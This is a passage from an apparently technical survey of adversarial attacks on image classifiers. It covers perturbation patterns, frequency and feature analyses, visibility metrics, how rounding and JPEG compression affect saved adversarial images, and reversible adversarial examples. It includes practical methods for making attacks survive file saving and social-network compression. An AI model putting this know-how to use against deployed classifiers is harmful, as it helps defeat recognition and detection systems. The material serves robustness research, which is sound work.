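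Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass for their difference would be enough. They therefore take fewer steps when the number of passes is limited. Other implementations crashed. The original Brendel–Bethge code stops if it cannot find a misclassified starting point for every image, TorchAttacks' DeepFool can fail when it processes images in batches, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can fail during projection.

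Some of AttackBench's results are inconsistent. On one robust CIFAR-10 network under L∞, TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD and ART's Brendel–Bethge attack each succeeded on only 7.6% of images, yet both have an optimality score of 63.2%. Under the formula, an attack with a success rate that low should score close to zero. When an implementation fails on many images, its success rate is safer to rely on than its optimality score.

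### Judging a reported attack

Eight questions cover the main ways in which a reported attack can mislead:

1. Does the report state the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and which images it counts?
2. Does the attack succeed on every image when the budget is unlimited?
3. Does accuracy keep falling as the budget grows, and are the results consistent across norms?
4. Do many steps work at least as well as one?
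5. Does the white-box attack beat transferred examples and random search?
6. Did the evaluator try a loss based on logits, and adapt the gradient to any rounding, randomness or loops in the defence?
7. Do the same code and settings bring an undefended network close to zero accuracy?
8. Does the report name the software, its settings and the total number of passes, including restarts?

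## What the perturbations look like

The norm and the update rule determine much of a perturbation's appearance. The rest comes from the gradient, which depends on the model, its training data and the image.

### Values and patterns

FGSM moves nearly every value up or down by the full ε, so a histogram of its changes has two spikes, at −ε and +ε. In a colour image, red, green and blue each move up or down separately, so every pixel gets one of eight colour shifts and the perturbation looks like coloured speckle. The speckle is as strong in a blank sky as on the object in front of it. On MNIST, the black background can only get brighter, which leaves grey specks around the digit. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes FGSM's patterns as easy to recognise.

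A PGD perturbation under L∞ also covers the whole image, but its values vary more. Many end up at or near ±ε, while others stop in between, as *b* did in the bent three-pixel example. If the attack stops at its first success, most changes may be well below ε.

An L2 step moves each pixel in proportion to its derivative, so the changes are uneven, with many tiny ones and a few large ones. The large ones often lie on or around the object. The average distances that Chen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 show how uneven they are. Dividing the L1 norm by 3,072 gives the mean change per colour value, and dividing the L2 norm by √3,072 gives the root-mean-square change. All figures are in levels:

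| Attack | Mean change | Root-mean-square change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8, before clipping | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 11 |
| EAD, with its L1 penalty | 0.5 | 2.8 | 43 |

L0 attacks concentrate the perturbation in the fewest pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 13 pixels per CIFAR-10 image for randomly chosen target classes, or about 1% of the image. Pixels changed by L0 attacks often look like isolated bright or dark dots.

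Published figures often show the perturbation on its own, amplified to make it visible. If the changes range from −8 to +8 levels, stretching them over the full range from black to white increases the contrast about 16 times. When each perturbation is scaled separately to fill that range, one of two levels looks as strong as one of 16. A fair comparison shows the original and adversarial images side by side at normal contrast.

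The part of a perturbation that causes misclassification can lie on pixels that contain nothing from the original picture. Bai and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels, then trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images. Clean accuracy was 95.63%, and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced it to zero. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant values after the attack, accuracy rose to 88.11%.

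They concluded that the perturbation was concentrated on the inserted pixels, which make up at least three quarters of the enlarged image. But sign steps would have changed the original pixels by similar amounts, so the experiment shows which changes caused the misclassification, not where the largest changes were. It also doesn't show that resetting pixels is a good defence, because the attack was not designed to account for the reset.

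### Are they just high-frequency noise?

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) measure the strength of each wave. Adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise, so many researchers assumed they were mainly high-frequency, and some proposed blurring or JPEG compression as a defence.

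Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency by running PGD on every test image. They computed the Fourier transform of each successful perturbation and averaged the strength at each frequency. For a normally trained network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so these perturbations are high-frequency only relative to natural images. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum like that of natural images.

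They also added single waves of a fixed L2 norm to images. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves with a norm of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. That norm is much larger than 6.1, the maximum L2 norm under an L∞ budget of 4/255, but constructing the waves required no gradient. An attacker could therefore still use many other frequencies if the high ones were removed.

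In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations vary between datasets. During PGD attacks on ResNet-18 networks, they computed the gradient of the largest logit with respect to the perturbation, applied the discrete cosine transform, and averaged the result over the validation images. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet.

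| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mostly high frequencies | Shifts towards low frequencies |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet | Low to middle frequencies | More concentrated in the same range |

The pattern was similar with the VGG-16 architecture and with L2 attacks. Shrinking the ImageNet images did not make the results resemble those for CIFAR-10, so image size alone does not explain the difference.

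A training experiment gives a possible reason. Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images and tested the networks on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network depended much more on low frequencies than the CIFAR-10 network, which could learn almost as well without most of them.

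The attack's update rule can add high frequencies. Suppose the gradient along a row of four pixels is (3, 1, −1, −3), a smooth slope. The DCT puts 99.5% of its energy in the slowest wave and 0.5% in the fastest. Taking the sign of each value gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which has a sharp edge in the middle, and raises the fastest wave's share to 15%. An L2 step only rescales the gradient, so it adds no new frequencies before clipping.

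*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that a perturbation's frequency content depends on both the dataset and the frequencies the model relies on. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, either the low or the high frequencies of a perturbation alone were enough to cause many errors. Maiya and colleagues attributed the frequency pattern only to the dataset, but their CIFAR-10 results changed with adversarial training, which supports the conclusion that the model also matters.

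Wavelets can also separate frequencies, by splitting an image into bands and then splitting each band again. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) compares clean and adversarial images band by band for FGSM and PGD, using four networks and three datasets. The images were least similar in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. This comparison measures how much a band changed relative to its original content, so a band with little content can look heavily perturbed even if the noise is spread evenly. None of the wavelets tested could fully separate the perturbation from the image.

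### Texture and how easily an image is attacked

Some images are easier to attack than others, and texture can help indicate which. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) proposes a score called object texture intensity, which needs no classifier. The method finds the main object in the image and applies a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. It then adds up the filter's absolute values inside the object and divides by the size of the whole image, so small objects and smooth objects both get low scores.

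Researchers ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and attacked the 10% with the lowest scores. At an L∞ budget of 10/255, the average success rate was about 13 percentage points higher than for randomly chosen images. The gain was about 12 points against adversarially trained models and 7 points for targeted attacks at 16/255. Object size alone generally predicted success better than the texture of the whole image, and the combined score predicted it best.

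These were transfer attacks, in which the perturbation came from a surrogate model, so the results don't establish how well the score predicts white-box success. Liang and colleagues' formal definition of the success rate also counts every image that the target model misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified before. They note that small or weakly textured objects are hard to classify anyway, which may account for some of the gain. However, low-scoring images also needed smaller perturbations in attacks that query the target model directly.

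Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that images with little visible evidence for their class lie closer to the decision boundary. The other is that strong texture protects an image from the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation. The first is more convincing because the second relies on a general claim about frequencies that does not hold for every dataset and model.

### Do perturbations contain real features?

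A perturbation can look like noise to a person and still contain information about a class. Ilyas and colleagues formalised this idea for two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number computed from an image, scaled to have a mean of zero. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature is positively correlated with the label. It is non-robust if this average becomes negative when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. For example, a feature with an average of 0.5 is useful, but it is non-robust if an attacker can lower y·f(x) by 1 for every image, because the average then falls to −0.5.

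To test whether networks use such features, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Make a small targeted perturbation that causes a standard network to classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on the original, unperturbed test set.

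They chose the target class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. Random targets make the visible content useless for predicting the new label. Fixed targets make it misleading, so a network that learned only the visible content would call real dogs cats and score close to zero on the test set.

The new networks nevertheless classified many ordinary images correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with similar results. These are the accuracies on unperturbed test images:

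| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas | ImageNet with fewer classes, Ilyas | CIFAR-10, Crawford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed towards random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed towards fixed classes | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Only the perturbations usefully linked the images to their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. With random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the perturbation slightly changed. This can't explain the fixed-target result, because relying on visible features there would lead to the wrong class.

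Shared features would also explain why perturbations transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images and tested them on the normal test set. When given ordinary training instead, the architectures that had scored higher on that test were also more easily misled by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

The main reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that some adversarial examples are faults in one classifier and contain no features of the target class. The method attacks one network while requiring that an ensemble of identically trained networks still assign the image its original label. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such examples, test accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, close to guessing.

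The examples that did not transfer were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training, only 3.9% of these examples kept their target label, and 85.7% returned to the original label. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled out other causes, so the useful question is how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more copies of each network from different random starts. They measured how far a perturbation changed the copies' average output and divided this by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A ratio near 1 suggests that the perturbation changed features which all the networks use, while a ratio near 0 suggests a fault in one network. The table gives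 the share of successful targeted examples on CIFAR-10 with a ratio below 0.10:

| L∞ budget | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Almost every successful example for the standard network changed shared features at the usual 8/255, but most did not at 1/255. Adversarial training made attacks succeed much less often at the smaller budgets, but over a third of the successes at 8/255 had a ratio below 0.10. That threshold is a matter of choice, and Crawford and colleagues believe the two kinds form a continuous spectrum.

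Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, arguing that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one set of CIFAR-10 images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with ordinary labels and with three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the result from the original images.

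In the worst of the four cases, robust features gave 79.1% of the original accuracy and non-robust features gave 30.7%. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts for a particular way of learning. That description is fair, and it is compatible with the explanation of attacks on ordinary classifiers, because those classifiers learn from labels and can use the shortcuts.

### When a perturbation resembles its target

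Perturbations made for adversarially trained networks more often show recognisable parts of the target class than those made for standard networks. Ilyas and colleagues started with an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those of a target image. With a standard network, the result still looked mostly like the starting image. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and found that images made with an adversarially trained network visibly resembled the target. Li and colleagues started from random noise and obtained edges and meaningful colours with an adversarially trained network, but only noise with a standard one.

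Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, so an attack has to alter the remaining patterns, which are closer to what people see. Yin and colleagues suggest that lower frequencies also make perturbations more recognisable, since some methods for visualising a network's features favour low frequencies to get clearer pictures. These pictures were reconstructed without a perturbation budget, so the resemblance to what people see is likely to be much fainter under a budget of 8/255.

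Training a network on robust-looking images does not necessarily make it robust. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network normally on images reconstructed from an adversarially trained one and reported good robust accuracy. In Crawford and colleagues' version of the experiment, the normally trained network kept 42.2% accuracy under perturbations of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Attacks on the normally trained network again mostly used non-robust features, which suggests that ordinary training had found these features even in the reconstructed images.

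### Measuring visibility

The most common image-quality measure is peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the standard formula, which for 8-bit images is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255) − 10 log₁₀(MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change in levels, and a higher PSNR means the images are closer. If every value changes by 4 levels, the MSE is 16 and the PSNR is 48.1 − 12.0 = 36.1 dB. If every value changes by 8 levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. Doubling all the changes lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

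For images of the same size, PSNR contains the same information as the L2 norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it equals 10 log₁₀(n) − 20 log₁₀‖δ‖₂, so an L2 norm of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image gives 40.9 dB. Turning 32 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels from black to white gives only 13.9 dB, although people may still read the digit easily. PSNR doesn't measure where the changes are or what they look like.

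The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and usually averages the results:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the mean levels in the two windows, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures how closely their patterns match. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero and are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images. Identical windows score 1.

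Three changes of 8 levels show why perturbations with equal norms can differ in visibility. The first brightens every pixel of a flat grey patch at level 128. The second adds a checkerboard of +8 and −8 to the same patch. The third adds an equally strong pattern to a textured patch with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 50. This pattern is assumed to have a mean of zero and to be unrelated to the texture.

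| Change | L∞, levels | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch, uniformly brighter | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |
| Grey patch, checkerboard | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Textured patch, unrelated pattern | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.99 |

A checkerboard perturbation of fixed amplitude has the same L∞ norm on a patch of clear sky as on a patch of lawn, and the same L2 norm if the patches are the same size. SSIM is lower for the sky because the checkerboard adds structure to a smooth area, while the lawn's texture hides it. An L∞ attack has the same limit for every pixel, so it can change the sky as much as the lawn.

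SSIM is also an imperfect measure of visibility. It barely changes when a brightness shift is uniform across each window, even if the shift forms a large patch that a person would notice. It may also drop for a checkerboard too fine to see at a normal viewing distance. Frequency alone does not determine visibility either. Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on the larger datasets at the budgets they tested, contrary to earlier arguments that such perturbations would be visible.

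A learned perceptual distance compares images through a trained neural network. The best-known example, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both images through the network and normalises the activations at several layers. It squares the differences between the two sets of activations, weights them by channel, averages them over the positions in each layer, and adds up the layers. The weights are fitted to human judgements about which of two altered images looks more like an original. LPIPS can respond to patterns that PSNR ignores, but its network may be sensitive to adversarial perturbations, so the distance can also fail to match what people see.

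Zhang and colleagues regard even SSIM as limited, and suggest that measuring imperceptibility may be as hard as classification. Reporting several measures is useful, but a claim that people cannot see a perturbation needs to be tested on people, using unamplified images at a stated size and viewing distance.

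## Saving the adversarial image as an ordinary image file

Most attacks treat pixel values as real numbers, so a pixel may end up at a value such as 113.52, which an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *DMS* that a few formats, such as TIFF and OpenEXR, can store fractions, but machine-learning applications rarely use them.

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can give it fractional pixel values, but an attacker targeting that classifier on a social network has to upload an image file. Researchers have often ignored this requirement. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) examined 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer-vision conferences. In 88% of them, the attacks produced arrays of real numbers that were not valid images.

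### Rounding, truncation and clipping

Rounding moves a value to the nearest whole level, so 113.52 becomes 114. Truncation drops the fraction, so 113.52 becomes 113. Clipping moves a value outside the range to the nearest limit, so 257.4 becomes 255, but it doesn't change 113.52. A valid image needs clipping and either rounding or truncation. Many programs truncate by default when they convert real numbers to integers, and without clipping they may turn 257 into 1.

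In the three-pixel example, the smallest L2 change lowers the score from 38 to exactly 0, so the conversion to whole levels decides whether the attack works:

| Conversion | Saved pixels | Perturbation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (113.52, 135.24, 124.38) | (−14.48, +7.24, −3.62) | 0 |
| Rounding | (114, 135, 124) | (−14, +7, −4) | 1 |
| Truncation | (113, 135, 124) | (−15, +7, −4) | −1 |
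| 2% overshoot, then rounding | (113, 135, 124) | (−15, +7, −4) | −1 |

Rounding lowers the score by only 37, so the attack fails. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, *a* rounds to 113 instead of 114, the score falls by 39, and the attack succeeds. Truncating the pixel values works here by luck, because it darkens *a*, which lowers the score. Truncating the perturbation instead gives (−14, +7, −3), and the attack fails with a score of 1.5.

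### How much rounding costs

The effect is simplest for FGSM, which changes every value by the same amount. Rounding removes the whole perturbation if ε is below half a level, and enlarges every change to a full level if ε is between half a level and one level.

Other attacks make changes of many sizes. Bonnet and colleagues modelled these changes as a random vector and found that rounding shrinks an ImageNet perturbation when its root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 levels. For much larger perturbations, rounding adds a mean squared error of 1/12 of a squared level per value. Over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, the L2 norm of that error is about 0.59 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than the total perturbation some attacks need.

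Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured the loss for 20 published tools with their default settings. They used targeted attacks where a tool offered them, on 100 ImageNet images or on MNIST digits. These are the success rates for six of the attacks:

| Attack | Dataset | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
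| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| JSMA | ImageNet | 96% | 96% |
| BIM | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |

Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some of their successful attacks when the images were saved, and eight lost more than half. BIM lost none because its steps are whole pixel levels. FGSM's small loss came from its budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, and disappeared when Bu and colleagues changed the budget to 76/255.

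The 10% figure probably understates what the Carlini–Wagner attack can do. Carlini and Wagner knew that rounding could undo their small perturbations, so they reported success rates only after rounding. When rounding undid an attack, they could restore it with a greedy search over nearby images with whole-number pixel values. Bu and colleagues' figure suggests that the attack needs this search.

### Boundary projection

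An attack can also round as it goes, so that later steps correct the damage. DDN does this, and so does boundary projection, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Walking on the Edge*. Boundary projection first takes steps of increasing length along the normalised gradient until the label changes. After that, the next step depends on the current label:

- If the label is wrong, the attack shortens the perturbation by moving at right angles to the gradient. Small moves in that direction barely change the loss, so the image should stay on the wrong side of the boundary.
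- If the label is correct, the attack moves along the gradient until the perturbation is slightly longer than before.

The target length is the current length multiplied by a factor γ in the first case and divided by γ in the second. This factor rises from 0.7 towards 1 during the run, so the adjustments shrink.

For example, suppose the attack on the three-pixel classifier has reached the perturbation (−20, 0, 0), where the score is −2. Moving at right angles to the gradient changes the perturbation to about (−15.2, +7.6, −3.8). This keeps the score at −2 but reduces the perturbation's length from 20 levels to 17.5. DDN would instead shrink all the changes by the same percentage, which could take the image back across the boundary.

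Boundary projection rounds the image after every step and adjusts the step to account for rounding. When shortening the perturbation, it searches for a step that gives the intended length after rounding. When moving along the gradient, it takes a step at least 0.1 long, with pixel values between 0 and 1, because rounding would probably cancel a shorter step on an ImageNet image.

Zhang and colleagues tested these choices on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3. Every version had a success rate of 100% on the images that the network originally classified correctly. These are the mean L2 distances:

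| When the attack rounds | 20 gradients | 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adapted steps | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Without rounding, the distance at 100 gradients was 0.16. Rounding error alone can't raise this to 1.43, since rounding changes each value by at most half a level, which adds at most 1.02 to the L2 distance. The attack probably needed a larger perturbation for the image to stay adversarial after a single rounding at the end.

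In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also compared boundary projection with other attacks on the same network. FGSM used one gradient per run, and the others used 100. For the fixed-budget attacks, they tried several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

| Attack on ImageNet | Success, rounded | Mean L2, rounded | Mean L2, not rounded | Success within L2 1, rounded |
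|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88% | 9.18 | 3.02 | 0% |
| BIM | 100% | 4.90 | 4.47 | 0% |
| PGD, L2 | 100% | 1.85 | 1.11 | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100% | 1.70 | 1.37 | 0% |
| DDN | 100% | 0.43 | 0.28 | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 100% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 100% |

The mean distances cover successful attacks only, and PGD without rounding succeeded on 95% of the images. With 20 gradients, boundary projection had a mean distance of 0.35, still lower than DDN's with 100. Boundary projection was slightly ahead of DDN on MNIST (1.37 against 1.41) but behind on CIFAR-10, where DDN succeeded on every image with a mean of 0.21 and boundary projection succeeded on 97% with a mean of 0.30. The limit of 100 gradients puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage.

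### Using the gradient to choose the rounding

An attacker can leave the attack unchanged and improve only the final rounding to integer pixel values. Zhu and colleagues' DMS method computes the gradient of the loss at the unrounded adversarial image. It rounds a value up if its derivative is positive and down if the derivative is negative, so each rounding should raise the loss.

In the three-pixel example, this rounding darkens *a* and *c* and brightens *b*. The perturbation (−14.48, +7.24, −3.62) becomes (−15, +8, −4), and the score is −2. If the budget is a whole number of levels, the rounded perturbation can't exceed it.

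If the attack still fails, DMS runs a second stage that scores the values with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a line between two versions of the image. DMS adds one level to the 20% of values that score highest for an increase, then subtracts one level from the 20% that score highest for a decrease. These changes can exceed the original budget.

Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images. These are some of their white-box success rates:

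| Network and attack | Rounding | Truncation | DMS, first stage | DMS, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, BIM | 86.19% | 90.87% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v3, PGD | 96.07% | 96.07% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v3, Carlini–Wagner | 24.59% | 82.00% | 96.32% | 97.59% |
| ResNet-50, Carlini–Wagner | 27.21% | 78.95% | 96.53% | 98.07% |
| VGG16, Carlini–Wagner | 33.71% | 75.32% | 92.67% | 95.49% |

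Truncation probably works better than rounding for the Carlini–Wagner attack because many of the attack's changes are tiny. If the attack lowers a pixel from 128 to 127.9, rounding restores it to 128, while truncation lowers it to 127 and enlarges a useful change of −0.1 to a full level. Truncation still removes small positive changes. Always rounding up enlarges those and removes small negative ones, and it gave a similar 81.37% on Inception v3.

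The benefit was much smaller when Zhu and colleagues tested the saved images on other networks, where DMS raised the success rate by about one percentage point on average.

Bonnet and colleagues had already proposed a gradient-guided method in 2020 that also limits the size of the perturbation. It first rounds every change towards zero, then reverses roundings, starting with those that add the least squared distance per unit of loss. A binary search finds how many roundings it must reverse, using at most 18 classifications.

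In the three-pixel example, the method starts from (−14, +7, −3). Reversing the rounding of *c* adds 14 to the squared length per point of score, compared with 14.5 for *a* and 15 for *b*. The method therefore reverses *c* and then *a*. This gives (−15, +7, −4), which changes the label. The perturbation is 17.0 levels long, while the one from DMS is 17.5.

With this method, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner did almost as well on 1,000 ImageNet images as they had without rounding. With 100 gradients each, all three then did better than DDN against an ordinary ResNet-50. The large gap in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark may therefore be due as much to plain rounding as to the attacks themselves.

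*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) later replaced the squared distance with a measure of how easily a statistical detector would pick up each change.

### Resizing and JPEG compression

Websites often resize and compress uploaded images, which can change a perturbation far more than rounding does. For example, halving an image's width and height may replace each 2×2 block with its average. Changes of +8, −8, −8 and +8 in a block then cancel, while four changes of +8 still average to +8. If the signs are random, the root-mean-square change falls from 8 levels to 4. An attacker who knows the resizing method can include it in the attack, since averaging has a simple derivative.

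JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, usually reduces the colour resolution, and splits the image into 8×8 blocks. It then applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, divides each resulting coefficient by a step size, and rounds the result. The steps are larger for high frequencies and for lower quality settings.

Suppose an attack adds the highest-frequency brightness wave to a flat grey block, with a strength of 40, which is a root-mean-square change of 5 levels. With the usual JPEG tables, the quantization step for this wave is 20 at quality 90 and 99 at quality 50. The wave survives at quality 90, because 40/20 is exactly 2, but disappears at quality 50, because 40/99 rounds to zero.

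Minimal perturbations are the most likely to stop working when the image is saved. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that JPEG compression sharply reduced DeepFool's success rate on CIFAR-10, even at quality 100. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often undid much of the damage from small FGSM perturbations but was not enough against larger ones.

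*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images at several compression strengths. The PSNR compares each adversarial image before and after compression, so a lower figure means stronger compression:

| PSNR after JPEG | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | BIM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 dB | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
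| 28 dB | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 25 dB | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 23 dB | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

The classifier labeled almost none of the BIM images correctly after light compression, but it labeled 45.2% correctly after stronger compression, at 25 dB. Compressing the images further lowered accuracy again in three of the four columns, presumably because it also damaged the picture.

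Compression protects less well when the perturbation is larger than necessary. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacked programs that detect AI-generated pictures. JPEG compression at quality 90 improved the detectors' performance only slightly, and most of the attacks still worked.

An attacker can also account for JPEG compression when computing the perturbation. JPEG's rounding step blocks the gradient, and *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) measured a gradient of exactly zero at qualities 50, 75 and 90. When the backward pass ignored the rounding, as in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), every pixel had a usable gradient. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) replaces the rounding with a smooth polynomial. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust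 Models* (2025) tested JPEG and two learned compression methods as defences, and all three were vulnerable to attacks that used gradients through the compression.

Designing an attack for one JPEG quality setting may not help at another. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) found that an attack designed for quality 25 was too closely fitted to that setting. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) adapt the compression while searching for a small perturbation. They report that their attack succeeds more often than earlier JPEG-resistant attacks with the same amount of perturbation.

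### Checking the saved file

The only reliable test is to classify the file itself. Bonnet and colleagues illustrated this with four PGD images for each of two ResNet-50 networks. After they saved the images as PNG files with ordinary rounding, only one of the eight still had a wrong label. The check has four steps:

1. Round and clip the adversarial image, then save it in a lossless format such as PNG.
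2. Reload the file and classify it with the same resizing and scaling that the real system uses.
3. If the label is correct again, use gradient-guided rounding or rerun the attack with a larger margin, then save and test again.
4. Subtract the original pixel levels from the reloaded ones and recompute the norm.

In the three-pixel example, the reloaded image is (113, 135, 124), with a score of −1. Its perturbation has an L2 norm of 17.0 levels, up from 16.9 before rounding. A reported success rate should count only files that pass the second step, and reported distances should come from the fourth step. If the website will compress the upload, the attacker should run the same check on a compressed copy.

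The adversarial image has to be saved with whole-number pixel values before anyone hides data in it. Reversible data hiding recovers exactly the image it started with, so if rounding has already restored the correct label, recovery won't bring the attack back. Restoring the original image also requires undoing the perturbation in the saved file, here (−15, +7, −4), rather than the real-valued one the attack produced. Hiding data changes the pixels again, so the attacker has to reclassify the final file.

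## Making the adversarial image reversible

A person who posts a photograph may want friends to see it without letting automated classifiers recognise what it shows. Ordinary encryption would hide the picture from both. An adversarial image stays visible to friends and misleads classifiers, but the picture stays altered. A reversible adversarial example misleads classifiers in the same way, and an authorised user can restore the original from it. *Emerging Applications of Reversible Data Hiding* (2018) gives two reasons for wanting reversibility: creators do not want to fool their own networks, and the perturbation interferes with later processing such as feature extraction.

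*A Deep Dive into Reversible Adversarial Examples* (Liu and Sakuma, 2024) lists two further uses. The owner of a commercial dataset could publish images that only authorised customers can restore. A marketplace could also use test images to check whether a model is authorised. An authorised model would restore the images and classify them correctly, while other models would misclassify them.

Most methods start with a white-box attack on a classifier that the image's owner can run. The owner knows the perturbation exactly because it is the difference between the saved original and adversarial images, and a small perturbation takes little space to record. The attack reliably fools the classifier it was computed on, but it is much less certain to work on someone else's.

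### Hiding data without losing the image

Reversible data hiding embeds a message in an image so that the receiver can read the message and also restore every pixel. One of the simplest methods is histogram shifting, which uses the most common pixel level in the image, here called *a*. The sender goes through the pixels in order and applies three rules:

- A pixel below *a* goes down by one level.
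- A pixel at *a* carries one bit. It stays at *a* for a 0 and goes down by one level for a 1.
- A pixel above *a* stays as it is.

In this row of ten pixels, the most common level is 131, and the message is 10110:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 130 | 131 | 131 | 129 | 131 | 132 | 131 | 128 | 131 | 130 |
| Bit | – | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | – | 1 | – | 0 | – |
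| Marked | 129 | 130 | 131 | 128 | 130 | 132 | 130 | 127 | 131 | 129 |

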